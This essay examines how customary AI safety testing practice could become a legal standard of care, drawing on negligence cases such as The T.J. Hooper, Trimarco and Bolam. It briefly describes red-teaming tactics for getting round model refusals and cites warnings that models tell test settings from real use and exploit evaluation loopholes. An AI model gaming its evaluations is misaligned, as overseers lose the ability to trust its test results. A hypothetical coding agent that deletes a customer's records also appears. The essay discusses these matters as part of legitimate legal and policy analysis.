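# How common practice in AI safety testing becomes a legal and moral standard

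## Custom, standards and the testing of AI systems

Companies that train advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, usually before release. They chose most of the methods themselves, with almost no law on the subject until recently and no long record of accidents from which to learn which tests work. Their choices also matter outside the companies. After an accident, a court may compare what one company did with what its competitors do. A legislature may borrow the industry's wording, and a company under criticism may answer that it tests its models the way everyone else does.

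In law, a custom is what most members of a trade do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Courts were arguing about how much weight to give custom long before anyone trained an AI model, mostly in negligence cases, where people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness.

### How developers test a model

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. The best-known evaluations come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models.

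To test whether its model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, a developer can ask the model questions written by biologists and compare its answers with those of experts. It can also run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, included uplift trials with novices, a measure of how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. An uplift trial comes closer than the questions to the danger people fear, although no trial lets novices build a weapon.

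Other testers assume that a model has a dangerous ability and try to get the model to use it. If the developer has trained the model to refuse requests for malicious software, for example, the testers rephrase the request, break it into innocent-looking pieces or present it as part of a story, and count how often the model complies. This is called red-teaming, after the military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Red-teaming can also target safeguards other than the model's refusals. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has red-teamed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal AI agents.

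Outsiders can do either kind of testing. In the simplest arrangement, a developer gives an independent group access to a model some weeks before launch, the group runs its own tasks, and the developer hears the findings while it can still delay the release or add protections. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and those companies have given it access to their models. Such an evaluator can test only what the company allows it to test.

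Developers interpret test results by comparing them with thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it does with the results. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR quoted in December 2025, set a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 gave them. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release.

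Developers have a good deal of room for judgement in deciding how to act on a test score. Microsoft's framework used qualitative thresholds, on the grounds that understanding of these risks was still at an early stage, while xAI's relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. Two developers could therefore run the same test, get the same score and respond differently, so there is not yet a common practice for acting on the results.

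The public learns the results mainly from the system card, a document that reports a model's safety evaluations and is usually issued with the model. The developer writes the card and decides how much to include. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) complain that these companies' safety practices are often so opaque that checking them is left to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire. Anyone trying to establish what developers customarily do therefore has to start from the developers' own accounts.

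### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a criminal uses a newly released model to write malicious software, the software shuts down hospital equipment, and a patient is hurt. The patient sues the developer for negligence, arguing that proper testing would have revealed what the model could do. To win, the patient must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each to the standard of more likely than not.

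Duty concerns whether the developer owed the patient a legal obligation to take care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that modern courts define the duty broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and that defendants seldom contest it, though this developer probably would. The case law collected under the model jury instruction that California judges use, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), includes the rule that a defendant has no duty to guard against the conduct of third parties unless a special relationship exists. The patient would reply that the developer had itself increased the danger, which is one of the exceptions Choi lists. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the developer owed a duty.

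Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is ordinarily reasonable care, meaning what a careful person would do in the same circumstances. The standard is objective. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) cite *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837 about a man whose hayrick caught fire by itself and damaged nearby buildings. His neighbours had warned him repeatedly, and he was liable even though he sincerely thought the rick was safe. For AI, Choi concludes that ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse, although the law would not expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that few others had put into practice.

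Causation has two parts. First, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. This requires showing that the missing test would have exposed the ability and that the developer would then have acted on it. Second, the harm must have been a foreseeable result of the carelessness. A developer may argue that it could not foresee a criminal's misuse, but courts have sometimes held that a careful defendant should expect hijackers.

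Damage means an actual injury, typically to a person's body or property. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket but has not committed negligence. Similarly, a developer that releases an untested model, however recklessly, owes no compensation for negligence if the release causes no such injury.

Custom bears mainly on breach. Other developers' practices can help a jury decide whether this developer was careful, but they are little help in deciding whether the law imposes a duty, and no help in deciding whether the patient was hurt. In *Doe v. USA Swimming* (2022), the trial judge told jurors that they could consider "customs or practices in the community" in deciding whether the organisation had acted reasonably. The plaintiff objected to the instruction, but the California Court of Appeal found no error.

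I say "mainly" because there are leaks.

If other developers run a test that regularly catches this sort of ability, that is some evidence that running the test would have caught it here, which helps the patient prove causation. Plaintiffs have also argued that a company took on a duty by adopting an industry policy. Hurwitz and Lu report that one such attempt failed in a case about purely economic loss.

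### Five things called "standard"

Lawyers on both sides of the hospital case would use the word "standard" constantly, and not always for the same thing.

| What "standard" can mean | Who makes it | Example | Its place in a negligence suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit, or custom | Nobody in particular | Testing for biological misuse before release, if most developers do it | Evidence of care or carelessness |
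| A company's own policy | One developer | A safety framework | Evidence, seldom decisive |
| A consensus standard | A standards body such as ISO | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Evidence, often through an expert witness |
| A statutory rule | A legislature or agency | California's Senate Bill 53, on frontier developers | Breaking it can sometimes establish breach by itself |
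| The legal standard of care | The courts | What a careful developer would have done | The measure itself |

The jury must apply only the last of these. A company can break its own policy without being negligent if the policy demanded more than reasonable care, and it can still be negligent while following a lax one. It can also rewrite the policy. For example, METR's December 2025 comparison quoted version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, while METR's index *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.

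A consensus standard has stronger backing because a committee had to agree on the text. Hurwitz and Lu reviewed 107 reported cases that discuss industry standards and found that courts almost never treat compliance as conclusive and rarely treat noncompliance as enough by itself. The sample is small, and the two lawyers drafted their survey with ChatGPT's help before revising it, so it is a better guide to the kinds of argument that come up than to how often each succeeds. Whether a standard reflects a consensus can also be disputed. In one of the cases, a party questioned whether the committee represented a broad section of the trade.

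Statutory rules work differently. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can by itself establish a lack of reasonable care. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of American law that courts often follow but need not, limits this to cases where the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred, the victim belongs to the class of people it protects, and the defendant has no accepted excuse. Obeying the statute does not establish reasonable care in the same way, because the statute normally sets a minimum and a careful person may have to do more.

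The same text can move from one row of the table to another. Adobe released the PDF format in 1993 as its own specification, and by 2008 it was an ISO standard. Similarly, Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so a company that departs from its own policy may also be breaking the law.

### From what developers do to what they ought to do

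"Standard practice" can mean the usual practice or the required one, and a speaker can switch between the two meanings without noticing. The claim that frontier developers test for biological misuse before release is descriptive, and someone could check it by reading system cards and counting the developers that do. The claim that they ought to run these tests is normative, and counting can't establish it without some further reason to think the common practice is a good one.

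Negligence law distinguishes how people usually behave from how they should behave. Choi describes a shift from the first standard, ordinary care, to the second, reasonable care. According to the Restatement, as quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, part of an open casebook for law students, "complying with custom confirms that the actor has behaved in an ordinary way." Compliance is evidence that the actor was not negligent, but a jury may still find negligence. A precaution can also be required even if few people take it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat owners were held liable for not equipping their boats with radios.

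The usual reason for treating custom as a standard is that people in a trade have seen what goes wrong, and their habits reflect some of what they learned. Hurwitz and Lu accept this for mature trades but doubt it for AI, where the customs are too new to have absorbed much experience. Their doubt seems right to the extent that the tests themselves are unproven, since developers who all run the same test could all miss the same problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

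Kierans and colleagues sound more confident about the legal side. They argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law, because American courts ask about reasonable practice and not merely common practice. But a court that is free to find a whole industry's practice inadequate is equally free to find a voluntary standard inadequate. Hurwitz and Lu would have little to dispute if "legal force" means that a jury may take a standard into account, but their survey is evidence against the claim if it means that the standard settles the case.

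Choi suggests that where experts disagree deeply about what ought to happen, the law can fall back on what they actually do, as it does with doctors and lawyers. Choi thinks this arguably suits AI while its methods are changing fast. The drawback is that the standard for what experts should do then rests mostly on what they already do.

A common practice in AI safety testing can become a standard through courts, legislation or public argument. In court, the parties have to prove the practice, usually through witnesses, and the jury weighs it against everything else in the case. A court considers the practice only after someone has suffered harm, and the verdict binds only the parties, though other developers will read it.

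A legislature can bind a whole industry before any accident happens, but according to Hurwitz and Lu, regulation has more often come slowly. Accidents expose weaknesses, the industry improves its practice, and regulators eventually write the improvement into rules, which took decades for cars. With AI, the written rules are arriving early. Developers began publishing frameworks with capability thresholds in 2023. METR compares these frameworks with Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for measurable tiers of risk defined by what a model can do. The companies published the idea first, but the resemblance does not prove that the legislators copied them.

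People can also appeal to custom in public argument, without a witness or a vote. A developer might tell a journalist that its testing matches that of its competitors, or a critic might name a test that the competitors run and this developer skipped. Unlike a jury, the audience has no judge to instruct it that custom is only evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal requirements. Where no statute applies and nobody has sued, public argument is the only one of the three kinds of argument that a developer has to answer.

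## The T.J. Hooper and the weight of industry custom in negligence law

The best-known American case on industry custom concerns coal barges. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three barges. They ran into a gale off New Jersey, and the last barge in each line sank with its coal. The owners of the barges and the coal blamed the tugs, which would have taken shelter if they had received a weather forecast, but neither had a working radio. The tugs' owner could answer that most tug companies did not supply radios, much as an AI developer might answer that its competitors do not run a particular safety evaluation.

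### The gale and the missing forecast

*The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932) is a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. By Judge Learned Hand's account, the tows passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight on 8 March in fair weather. By the next noon a gale was blowing. On one of the two lost barges, the tubes of the steam pump burst, and on the other, a temporary bulkhead collapsed and let coal clog the pump. Hand thought sound barges would probably have survived, and he held both the barges and the tugs unseaworthy. But he wrote that a tug master had no business "putting his tow to every test which she will survive".

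The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten in the evening. The morning forecast was for increasing winds from the east and southeast. One northbound master heard the substance of it, saw his barometer falling, and put in at the Breakwater. Three other tows followed him. The evening forecast was worse, with winds becoming "fresh to strong". The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have put in if he had received a report like that.

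Hand therefore had good evidence of what people in the trade would have done with the missing information, which is often guesswork. In a suit over a skipped evaluation, the equivalent would be evidence that a rival ran the test, saw the result and delayed its release.

Both masters owned radios, which were on board but out of order. The sets were "partly a toy, partly a part of the equipment", and the company neither supplied nor supervised them. An adequate set cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. Hand's court upheld a decree that made each tug and its barge jointly liable to the cargo owners, and made each tug pay half the loss of its barge. The formal question was whether the tugs were "unseaworthy". Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, explains that this amounted to asking whether the owner had equipped them negligently.

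### Two accounts of the same trade

The trial judge had found in 1931 that carrying a radio was close to a universal practice among coastwise tugs. That finding made the case easy, because the owner had fallen behind the rest of the trade. Hand, however, wrote that only one line equipped its tugs with sets and that the rest relied on their crews, "so far as they can be said to have relied at all". He concluded that "there was no custom at all as to receiving sets" and found the owner at fault anyway.

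The two judges may have been describing the same fleet. If most masters brought their own sets aboard, then nearly every tug had a radio but almost no owner had supplied one. According to Hemel, later scholars who re-examined the record put the share of East Coast tugs with radios at 90% or more. A New Jersey court in *La Russa v. Four Points at Sheraton* (2003) summarised *The T.J. Hooper* as a finding of fault despite a custom of leaving radios to the crew. Whether the owner had followed custom therefore depends on how the custom is worded. Many more tugs would fit "tugs carry radios" than "owners provide radios and keep them working". The same will be true of AI. Many more developers may "test for misuse" than "pay an independent group to test for misuse and wait for the answer", and each side in a lawsuit will prefer the wording that supports its case.

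The disagreement also affects the case's value as a precedent. On the trial judge's facts, the case establishes only that a firm can be at fault for lagging behind its trade, which did not require overruling a custom. On Hand's facts it goes further, though not as far as his most famous sentences. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and that with some vital precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". But some tugs had sets and some did not, and he said that in such a case the court need not pause before finding that those who had thought the device necessary were right and the others were too slack. The court did not need the remark about universal disregard for its decision, so the remark is a dictum. Later courts may find it persuasive, and many have, but it does not bind them.

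Later judges have read the case in more than one way. A federal judge in Ohio, in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Crofters* (1972), took it to mean that courts override an industry's custom only when later technology has made the custom negligent. In *Poignant v. United States* (1955), a judge on Hand's own court wrote separately because his colleagues seemed to require proof that comparable ships generally had the safety feature in dispute. He thought *The T.J. Hooper* did not require such proof.

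A plaintiff can quote Hand to argue that every AI developer should have run a test that none of them ran, but the result in *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't match those facts. The decision is much closer to a case where the plaintiff can name even one rival that ran the test.

### When ordinary usage was the whole test

Hand rejected a rule that some courts had applied strictly. In *Titus v. Bradford* (1890), Justice Mitchell of Pennsylvania considered a railway that carried standard car bodies on narrow-gauge trucks. Witnesses on both sides agreed that railways regularly did this, and Mitchell found no evidence of negligence. He wrote that employers are liable for negligence, not for danger, and that the "unbending test" of negligence is the ordinary usage of the business.

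Pennsylvania's judges applied ordinary use literally as the test for negligence. *Leonard v. Herrmann* (1900) repeated the test and added that a jury could not set up any other. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1902) collected earlier decisions to the same effect. An employer was not negligent merely because a special device, not in common use, would have prevented the accident, even if some people thought the device valuable. On Hand's version of the facts, the tug owner would have won in Pennsylvania, because radios used by one line would have counted as a special device.

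The rule also worked only in the employer's favor. In *Cunningham v. Fort Pitt Bridge Works* (1901), the court pointed out that following ordinary usage disproved negligence, but departing from it did not prove negligence.

Mitchell reasoned partly from fairness, arguing that the law should hold nobody to more than the average skill of his trade. The court in *Leonard* also feared that, without a fixed test, an employer's methods would be open to review by people "often utterly incompetent to form any intelligent opinion of the matter". The wording insults jurors, but this is the better of the two reasons, and it has some force for AI. Jurors can understand what a radio does for a tug, but it is harder for them to judge whether a developer used enough prompts, or the right ones, to find out what a model would do for a determined criminal.

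The Pennsylvania rule excuses a careless employer as long as its competitors are equally careless. If they all leave out the same guard rail to save money, each can cite common practice in its defence. Hand replied that an industry "never may set its own tests", however persuasive its customs are.

### Evidence, but not the answer

American courts now mostly treat custom as relevant but not decisive. Under section 295A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the customs of others in like circumstances are factors to take into account, but they do not control where a reasonable person would not follow them. Under section 13 of the Restatement (Third), compliance with custom is evidence of care, and departure from it is evidence of negligence if the departure increases the risk. Neither requires the jury to reach a particular verdict.

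*Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, shows how this works in a trial. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was sliding open the glass door of his bathtub when it shattered and cut him badly. The door was ordinary glass that looked like safety glass. An expert testified that shatterproof materials had been coming into common use for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s. The landlord's managing agent agreed that since at least 1965, landlords who had to install shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass. The jury set damages at $400,000 and reduced them by 40% for Trimarco's own carelessness.

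An intermediate court dismissed the case on the ground that nobody had warned the landlord about this door. New York's highest court disagreed and held that the evidence of custom was enough to support the verdict. It still ordered a new trial on liability, because the jurors had heard about a safety-glass statute that did not apply to doors installed before July 1973.

Judge Fuchsberg's opinion explains that custom carries weight because it reflects the experience and judgement of many people, shows that a precaution is feasible, and gives others in the trade a chance to learn the safe way. A custom need not be universal, but it must be well enough defined within the same line of business that the defendant either knew of it or was careless not to. Even then, the jury must be satisfied that the custom is reasonable, because customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else". Fuchsberg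 quoted Justice Holmes, who had written decades earlier that "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence".

The custom concerned new glass, but Trimarco's door was old. The court left the jury to decide whether the low price and growing use of safety glass had made a once acceptable door unacceptable. An AI developer could be in the landlord's position if it runs a new evaluation on each new model but still sells an older model that it never tested that way. Under the reasoning in *Trimarco*, a jury could consider the practice with new models, though that practice would not prove that the developer should have gone back to test the old one.

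Departing from a custom usually hurts a defendant more than complying with one helps, even though the two halves of the modern rule are symmetrical on paper. Fuchsberg's reasons all count against the landlord who used plain glass when others had stopped. Other landlords had recognised the danger and shown that the remedy was workable, and he could have copied them, so he has to explain why he didn't. The landlord who used the same glass as everyone else has shown only that he was average, and the plaintiff can still argue to jurors who have just heard about the injury that the average was too low.

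A shared practice of running a test is better evidence of what reasonable care requires than a shared practice of not running it, partly because precautions cost money. If most firms in a trade pay for a precaution, they probably think it is worth having. If most leave it out, they may have considered and rejected it, but they may also be saving money at someone else's expense or never have thought of it. The jury can't tell which from the custom alone.

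A defendant that departs from custom can still have a good defense. Suppose most developers give their models a standard set of biology questions, and one developer instead runs a demanding uplift trial with novices. The change has probably not increased the risk, and the jury may well consider that developer the most careful of them all.

### Burden, probability and loss

If custom does not decide the case, jurors need some other way to measure care. Hand offered one fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), where the question was whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant on board. Call the burden of a precaution B, the probability of the accident P and the resulting loss L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

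B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so in Hemel's version of the test, P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of an accident.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can spend $2 million on one extra evaluation before releasing a model. The evaluation would cut the chance that the release leads to a $500 million harm from 3% to 2%. The expected loss would fall from $15 million to $10 million, and the $5 million saved is more than the evaluation costs. By Hand's formula, a careful developer would run it, even though no rival does. In Pennsylvania in 1900, the fact that no rival ran it would have won the case for the developer. Under the modern rule, the jury would hear about both the calculation and the rivals' practice.

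The calculation should use the reduction in risk, not the whole risk. An $8 million evaluation with the same effect would cost less than the total risk of $15 million, but it would reduce that risk by only $5 million.

The calculation is only as good as the 3% and the 2%. A shipping company could in principle count voyages, gales and sinkings. No developer has released enough dangerous models to count anything comparable, and the effect of one extra test is harder to estimate than the overall risk. Small changes in that effect reverse the answer:

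| Chance of harm with the extra test | Expected saving | Saving after the $2 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | $5 million | $3 million gain |
| 2.6% | $2 million | Nothing |
| 2.8% | $1 million | $1 million loss |

Suppose the plaintiff's expert testifies that the test would have cut the chance to 2.0%, and the developer's expert says 2.8%. Jurors who find the two equally believable would expect a saving of $3 million, so the developer was careless. If they give the plaintiff's expert only a one-in-five chance of being right, the expected saving is $1.8 million and the developer was careful. The verdict changes at one in four. A finding of negligence could thus depend on whether jurors give the plaintiff's expert a 20% or a 30% chance of being right, a difference no jury can reliably judge.

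The other quantities are uncertain too. The burden includes any delay to the release and the other tests that the same staff could have run. Lowering the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one in 100,000 is also worth $5 million, but nobody can measure a reduction that small. Plaintiffs can therefore justify nearly any test by assuming that it achieves such a reduction, and defendants can dismiss it by assuming that it achieves none.

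The formula is still useful for identifying the facts that matter, especially how many failures the extra test would catch that the developer's existing tests miss. If the developer already runs five similar tests, a sixth may add very little. But when nobody can supply believable numbers, the formula is harder to apply than custom, because a witness can at least describe what other developers did. Hemel cites the legal scholar Richard Wright, who found that judges rarely cite Hand's formula and use it even less, possibly because they have noticed this problem.

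### The economic defence of custom

Some scholars think Hand was wrong to give custom so little authority. William Landes and Richard Posner, who apply economics to law, argued that if a safety device is worth much more to the customer than it costs, it is "impossible to understand why the device is not customary in the industry", as Hemel quotes them. If radios prevent enough sinkings, shippers will pay extra for tugs that have them to protect their coal, and some tug company will install radios to earn the extra money. If no company does, radios are probably not worth the price. A judge looking back at one disaster is unlikely to know better than the hundreds of people who were buying and selling towage.

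Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, traced the history of custom in negligence law and was harsher still, calling Hand's opinion "a populist manifesto for the tort law". By Hemel's account, he also accused Hand of misreading the facts and taking precedents out of context. The case does fit the economic argument in that the barge owner was the tugs' customer and sued under a towing contract, so the two companies could have bargained over radios.

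The 90% figure, however, conflicts with Hand's statement that there was no custom. It also makes *The T.J. Hooper* a poor example of a court overriding an efficient custom. By that count, most tugs had radios, as Landes and Posner would predict, but the radios on this owner's tugs were broken.

Posner later had a chance to apply the theory as a judge, in *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* (Posner, 1993). A barge broke loose from a dock on a Chicago canal almost five days after it arrived, and hit another dock and two boats. By custom, a barge's owner tied it up and the dock's operator inspected the ropes while it stayed there. But this operator received about one barge a year and employed nobody who could inspect one.

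Posner treated custom differently for strangers and for trading partners. The people whose boats were hit had no dealings with either company, so their losses would influence the companies only through lawsuits. The custom might well be too lax, and for such victims he thought Hand's principle "obviously sound". The barge company and the dock company, however, were part of the same transport business, and custom had divided the safety work between them. Posner told the trial judge to concentrate on whether each company had done its customary part, without analysing the costs and benefits of barge transport "from the ground up". He presented the general theory tentatively, introducing it with "it could be argued". His colleague Judge Wood agreed with the result but preferred the traditional comparison of fault to Posner's comparison of costs.

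Hemel has an answer to Landes and Posner that works even when the victims are customers. A tug owner may not know whether a radio is worth buying, and finding out may cost more than it saves. In Hemel's example, a radio costs 7, and the expected loss from accidents without one is 10. With a radio, the expected loss falls to either 1 or 9, and the owner thinks these equally likely. The radio saves 5 on average, so he doesn't buy it. He could pay 2 to find out which figure is right before deciding, but his total expected cost would then be 11 instead of 10, so it is rational for him to do nothing.

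If a hundred owners are in the same position, the answer is worth 1 to each of them, or 100 in total, and costs 2 to discover. No owner pays for it because the others could use the result for free. A lawsuit changes this because a plaintiff with 1,000 at stake will gladly spend 2 on an expert, and if the court publishes its conclusion, the whole trade learns from it. Hemel admits that most cases settle, that others end on points unrelated to the precaution, and that judges and juries make mistakes. He also admits that the argument is weaker in an industry with only a few firms, since a dominant firm keeps more of the benefit of its own research.

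### AI customers and everyone else

The economic defence of industry custom is strongest when the victim is a customer, such as a software company that pays for an AI coding agent which then deletes its records. The company can move to a competitor, demand a lower price or insist on a warranty. If developers customarily release agents after only brief tests for this sort of mistake, perhaps their customers prefer to get the product sooner and keep backups.

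That assumes customers know what they are buying. A coal shipper could ask whether a tug had a radio and understand the answer. A company that asks whether a developer tested its agent for destructive mistakes may be told yes and be unable to judge how good the tests were, particularly when the developer also writes the system card. Hemel's point about research also applies, because rivals can copy any published finding about which tests work. The small number of frontier developers helps the defence of custom here, since a large developer has good reason to study its own product's failures. But Hemel notes that market power also casts doubt on whether competition produced the custom, and customers with few alternatives can't do much to improve it. Custom therefore deserves some weight for paying customers, and more when the customer is a large business with its own engineers than when it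 is someone using a chatbot at home.

Custom could be most useful in dividing responsibility between companies. Suppose a firm builds a medical assistant on a developer's model, and by custom the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities while the firm tests the finished product. If the developer skips its tests without telling the firm, the firm can complain that it relied on the usual arrangement. Posner reasoned the same way about the dock operator, which should have warned the barge's owner that nobody would be inspecting the ropes.

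A patient whose hospital's equipment was shut down by malicious software never bought anything from the developer and could not have paid a little more for a safer model. If the developer and all its rivals leave out a test, each saves the cost of running it, and the losses fall on people who are not their customers. Such a custom can last for years and suit everyone who has a say in it, yet still be much too lax.

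The problem may be even worse, because in this example the criminal is the customer. Posner's market makes firms respond to what buyers want, and this buyer wants weaker safeguards. Honest customers may not mind strong safeguards, but they gain little from them and may be annoyed when the model refuses a harmless request. Many evaluations for dangerous abilities deal with harms of this kind, including biological weapons and attacks on computer systems, where most of the victims would be strangers. For these harms, the economic argument gives almost no reason to defer to industry custom.

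The argument about competence in *Leonard* does not depend on contracts, though, because jurors are no better at judging a biological-misuse evaluation when the victim had no contract with the developer. A court that deferred to developers in such a case would have to justify it by distrust of a jury's ability to second-guess specialists. Courts continued to accept that reason for doctors long after they had stopped accepting it for railways.

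## Medicine, where custom long set the standard of care

For much of the twentieth century, an American doctor who proved that he had followed common practice usually won the case, while a tug owner who proved that his boats carried the same equipment as everyone else's had only given the jury one piece of evidence. Courts held doctors to a professional standard, meaning a standard of care set by the profession's accepted practice, which the parties proved through expert witnesses. The torts scholar William Prosser described this as the privilege of "setting their own legal standards of conduct", which courts denied to almost everyone else. If AI developers had the same privilege, a developer that skipped a safety evaluation could defend itself by proving that its competitors skip it too.

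### Why courts deferred to doctors

Doctors did not always have the privilege of being judged by their own customs. Peters, a law professor, writes in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024) that courts still held doctors to ordinary care at the beginning of the twentieth century, and that their legal privileges grew with their social standing. Peters finds two main reasons for the courts' deference.

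One reason courts deferred to medical custom is that they doubted whether jurors could judge medical treatment. In 1937 Missouri's highest court objected to letting jurors call a method negligent after testimony that the most skilful surgeons uniformly used it. Pennsylvania's judges had earlier expressed much the same worry about jurors in cases against employers. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*, adds that a bad result may prejudice jurors against a doctor whose decision was sensible when he made it.

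Courts also deferred to medical custom because they trusted doctors to put patients ahead of money. In a 1985 case against Volkswagen, the Arizona Supreme Court used this trust to explain why doctors could set their own standard of care and automotive engineers could not. Car design is also hard for jurors to follow, so difficulty alone can't have been enough. AI developers could easily show that their work is difficult, but they would also have to persuade a court that they resemble doctors more than carmakers in putting other people ahead of money.

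### How a patient proves the standard

A patient who sues a doctor normally has to prove what treatment the profession's standard required, that the doctor departed from it, and that the departure caused the injury. Jurors learn the standard from expert witnesses, who are usually other doctors. If no expert will testify that the doctor fell short of the standard, the patient generally has no case.

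Courts once applied a locality rule, which held a rural doctor only to the standard of doctors in the same or similar communities and required expert witnesses to come from those communities. The rule protected doctors who lacked a city hospital's equipment, but it left patients with fewer possible witnesses. Washington's highest court abandoned it in 1967. Simon reports in *Medical Malpractice* (2021) that most states now accept experts from anywhere in the country.

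Under the respectable-minority rule, also known as the two-schools-of-thought doctrine, a doctor may depart from what most doctors do if a respectable minority of the profession supports the treatment. In *McCourt v. Abernathy* (1995), South Carolina's highest court explained that medicine is inexact and that a difference of opinion between doctors is not malpractice. The court still upheld the verdict against two doctors whose patient had died of sepsis after pricking her finger, because both experts for her side said the doctors' treatment fell far below any acceptable standard.

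The respectable-minority rule would work oddly for AI. So few companies develop frontier AI that one can be a large minority of the trade. If its own habits counted as a school of thought, it could never fall below the standard. A court would have to look for support from people outside the company.

Even under the professional standard, custom did not always protect doctors. If a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, jurors could find negligence without expert testimony, even if surgeons customarily relied on nurses to count the sponges. Peizer also describes a 1962 Louisiana case in which a radiologist had not checked a patient's records. The court rejected custom as a defence after other doctors testified that the custom was faulty and contrary to their training.

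When a doctor had left out a test, though, custom was usually a good defence. In 1951 Washington's highest court cleared a doctor who had not X-rayed an ankle after putting it in a cast, since other doctors did not do so either. In *Palandjian v. Foster* (2006), as Simon tells it, a Massachusetts doctor had not ordered an endoscopy that would have found a patient's stomach cancer. The patient had relatives with the disease, but none in his immediate family, and no study at the time linked such a history to a higher risk. The doctor had done what the average practitioner would have done and won the case.

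### From Bolam to Bolitho

English law reached a similar position through a judge's instructions to a jury. In 1954 John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression at a London hospital. The doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, the staff did not hold him down, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors disagreed about whether relaxants and restraint did more good than harm. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Mr Justice McNair told the jurors that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

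A doctor can meet the *Bolam* test by following a practice that only a responsible minority of doctors accept. The test's weakness was that a hospital could often win simply by finding respectable experts who would have done the same thing.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added a check. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties, and a doctor did not come when a nurse called. Patrick had a cardiac arrest and suffered severe brain damage. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come. But she testified that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had, and the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have done so. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis, meaning they must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible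 conclusion. He added that a judge would very seldom be right to reject the view of a competent expert, and he did not do so here, so the family lost.

In 2015 the UK Supreme Court stopped using *Bolam* to decide what doctors must tell patients about risks, but the test still governs diagnosis and treatment, subject to *Bolitho*.

If an English court applied *Bolitho* to an AI developer, an expert could not defend a skipped evaluation just by testifying that good developers skip it. The expert would have to give a reason, for example that another test already measures the same ability. This seems sensible, because a judge who could not design a biology evaluation can still notice when nobody can explain why a developer left one out.

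### Helling v. Carey

The closest medical parallel to an omitted AI evaluation is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling first saw two ophthalmologists, Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin, in 1959 for nearsightedness, and they fitted her with contact lenses. From 1963 she kept coming back with irritated eyes, which they blamed on the lenses. In October 1968 Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

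Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but did test younger patients whose symptoms suggested it. Carey testified that the disease affected at most about one in 25,000 people under 40 and 2 to 3% of people over 40. By those figures, it was at least 500 times as common in the older group.

The jury found for the doctors, and an appeals court agreed. The state's highest court reversed and held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, leaving a new jury to decide only how much they owed. The majority described the pressure test as simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and wrote that the one young person with glaucoma was "entitled to the same protection" as patients over 40. It also quoted Learned Hand's view that some precautions are so imperative that even universal disregard does not excuse leaving them out.

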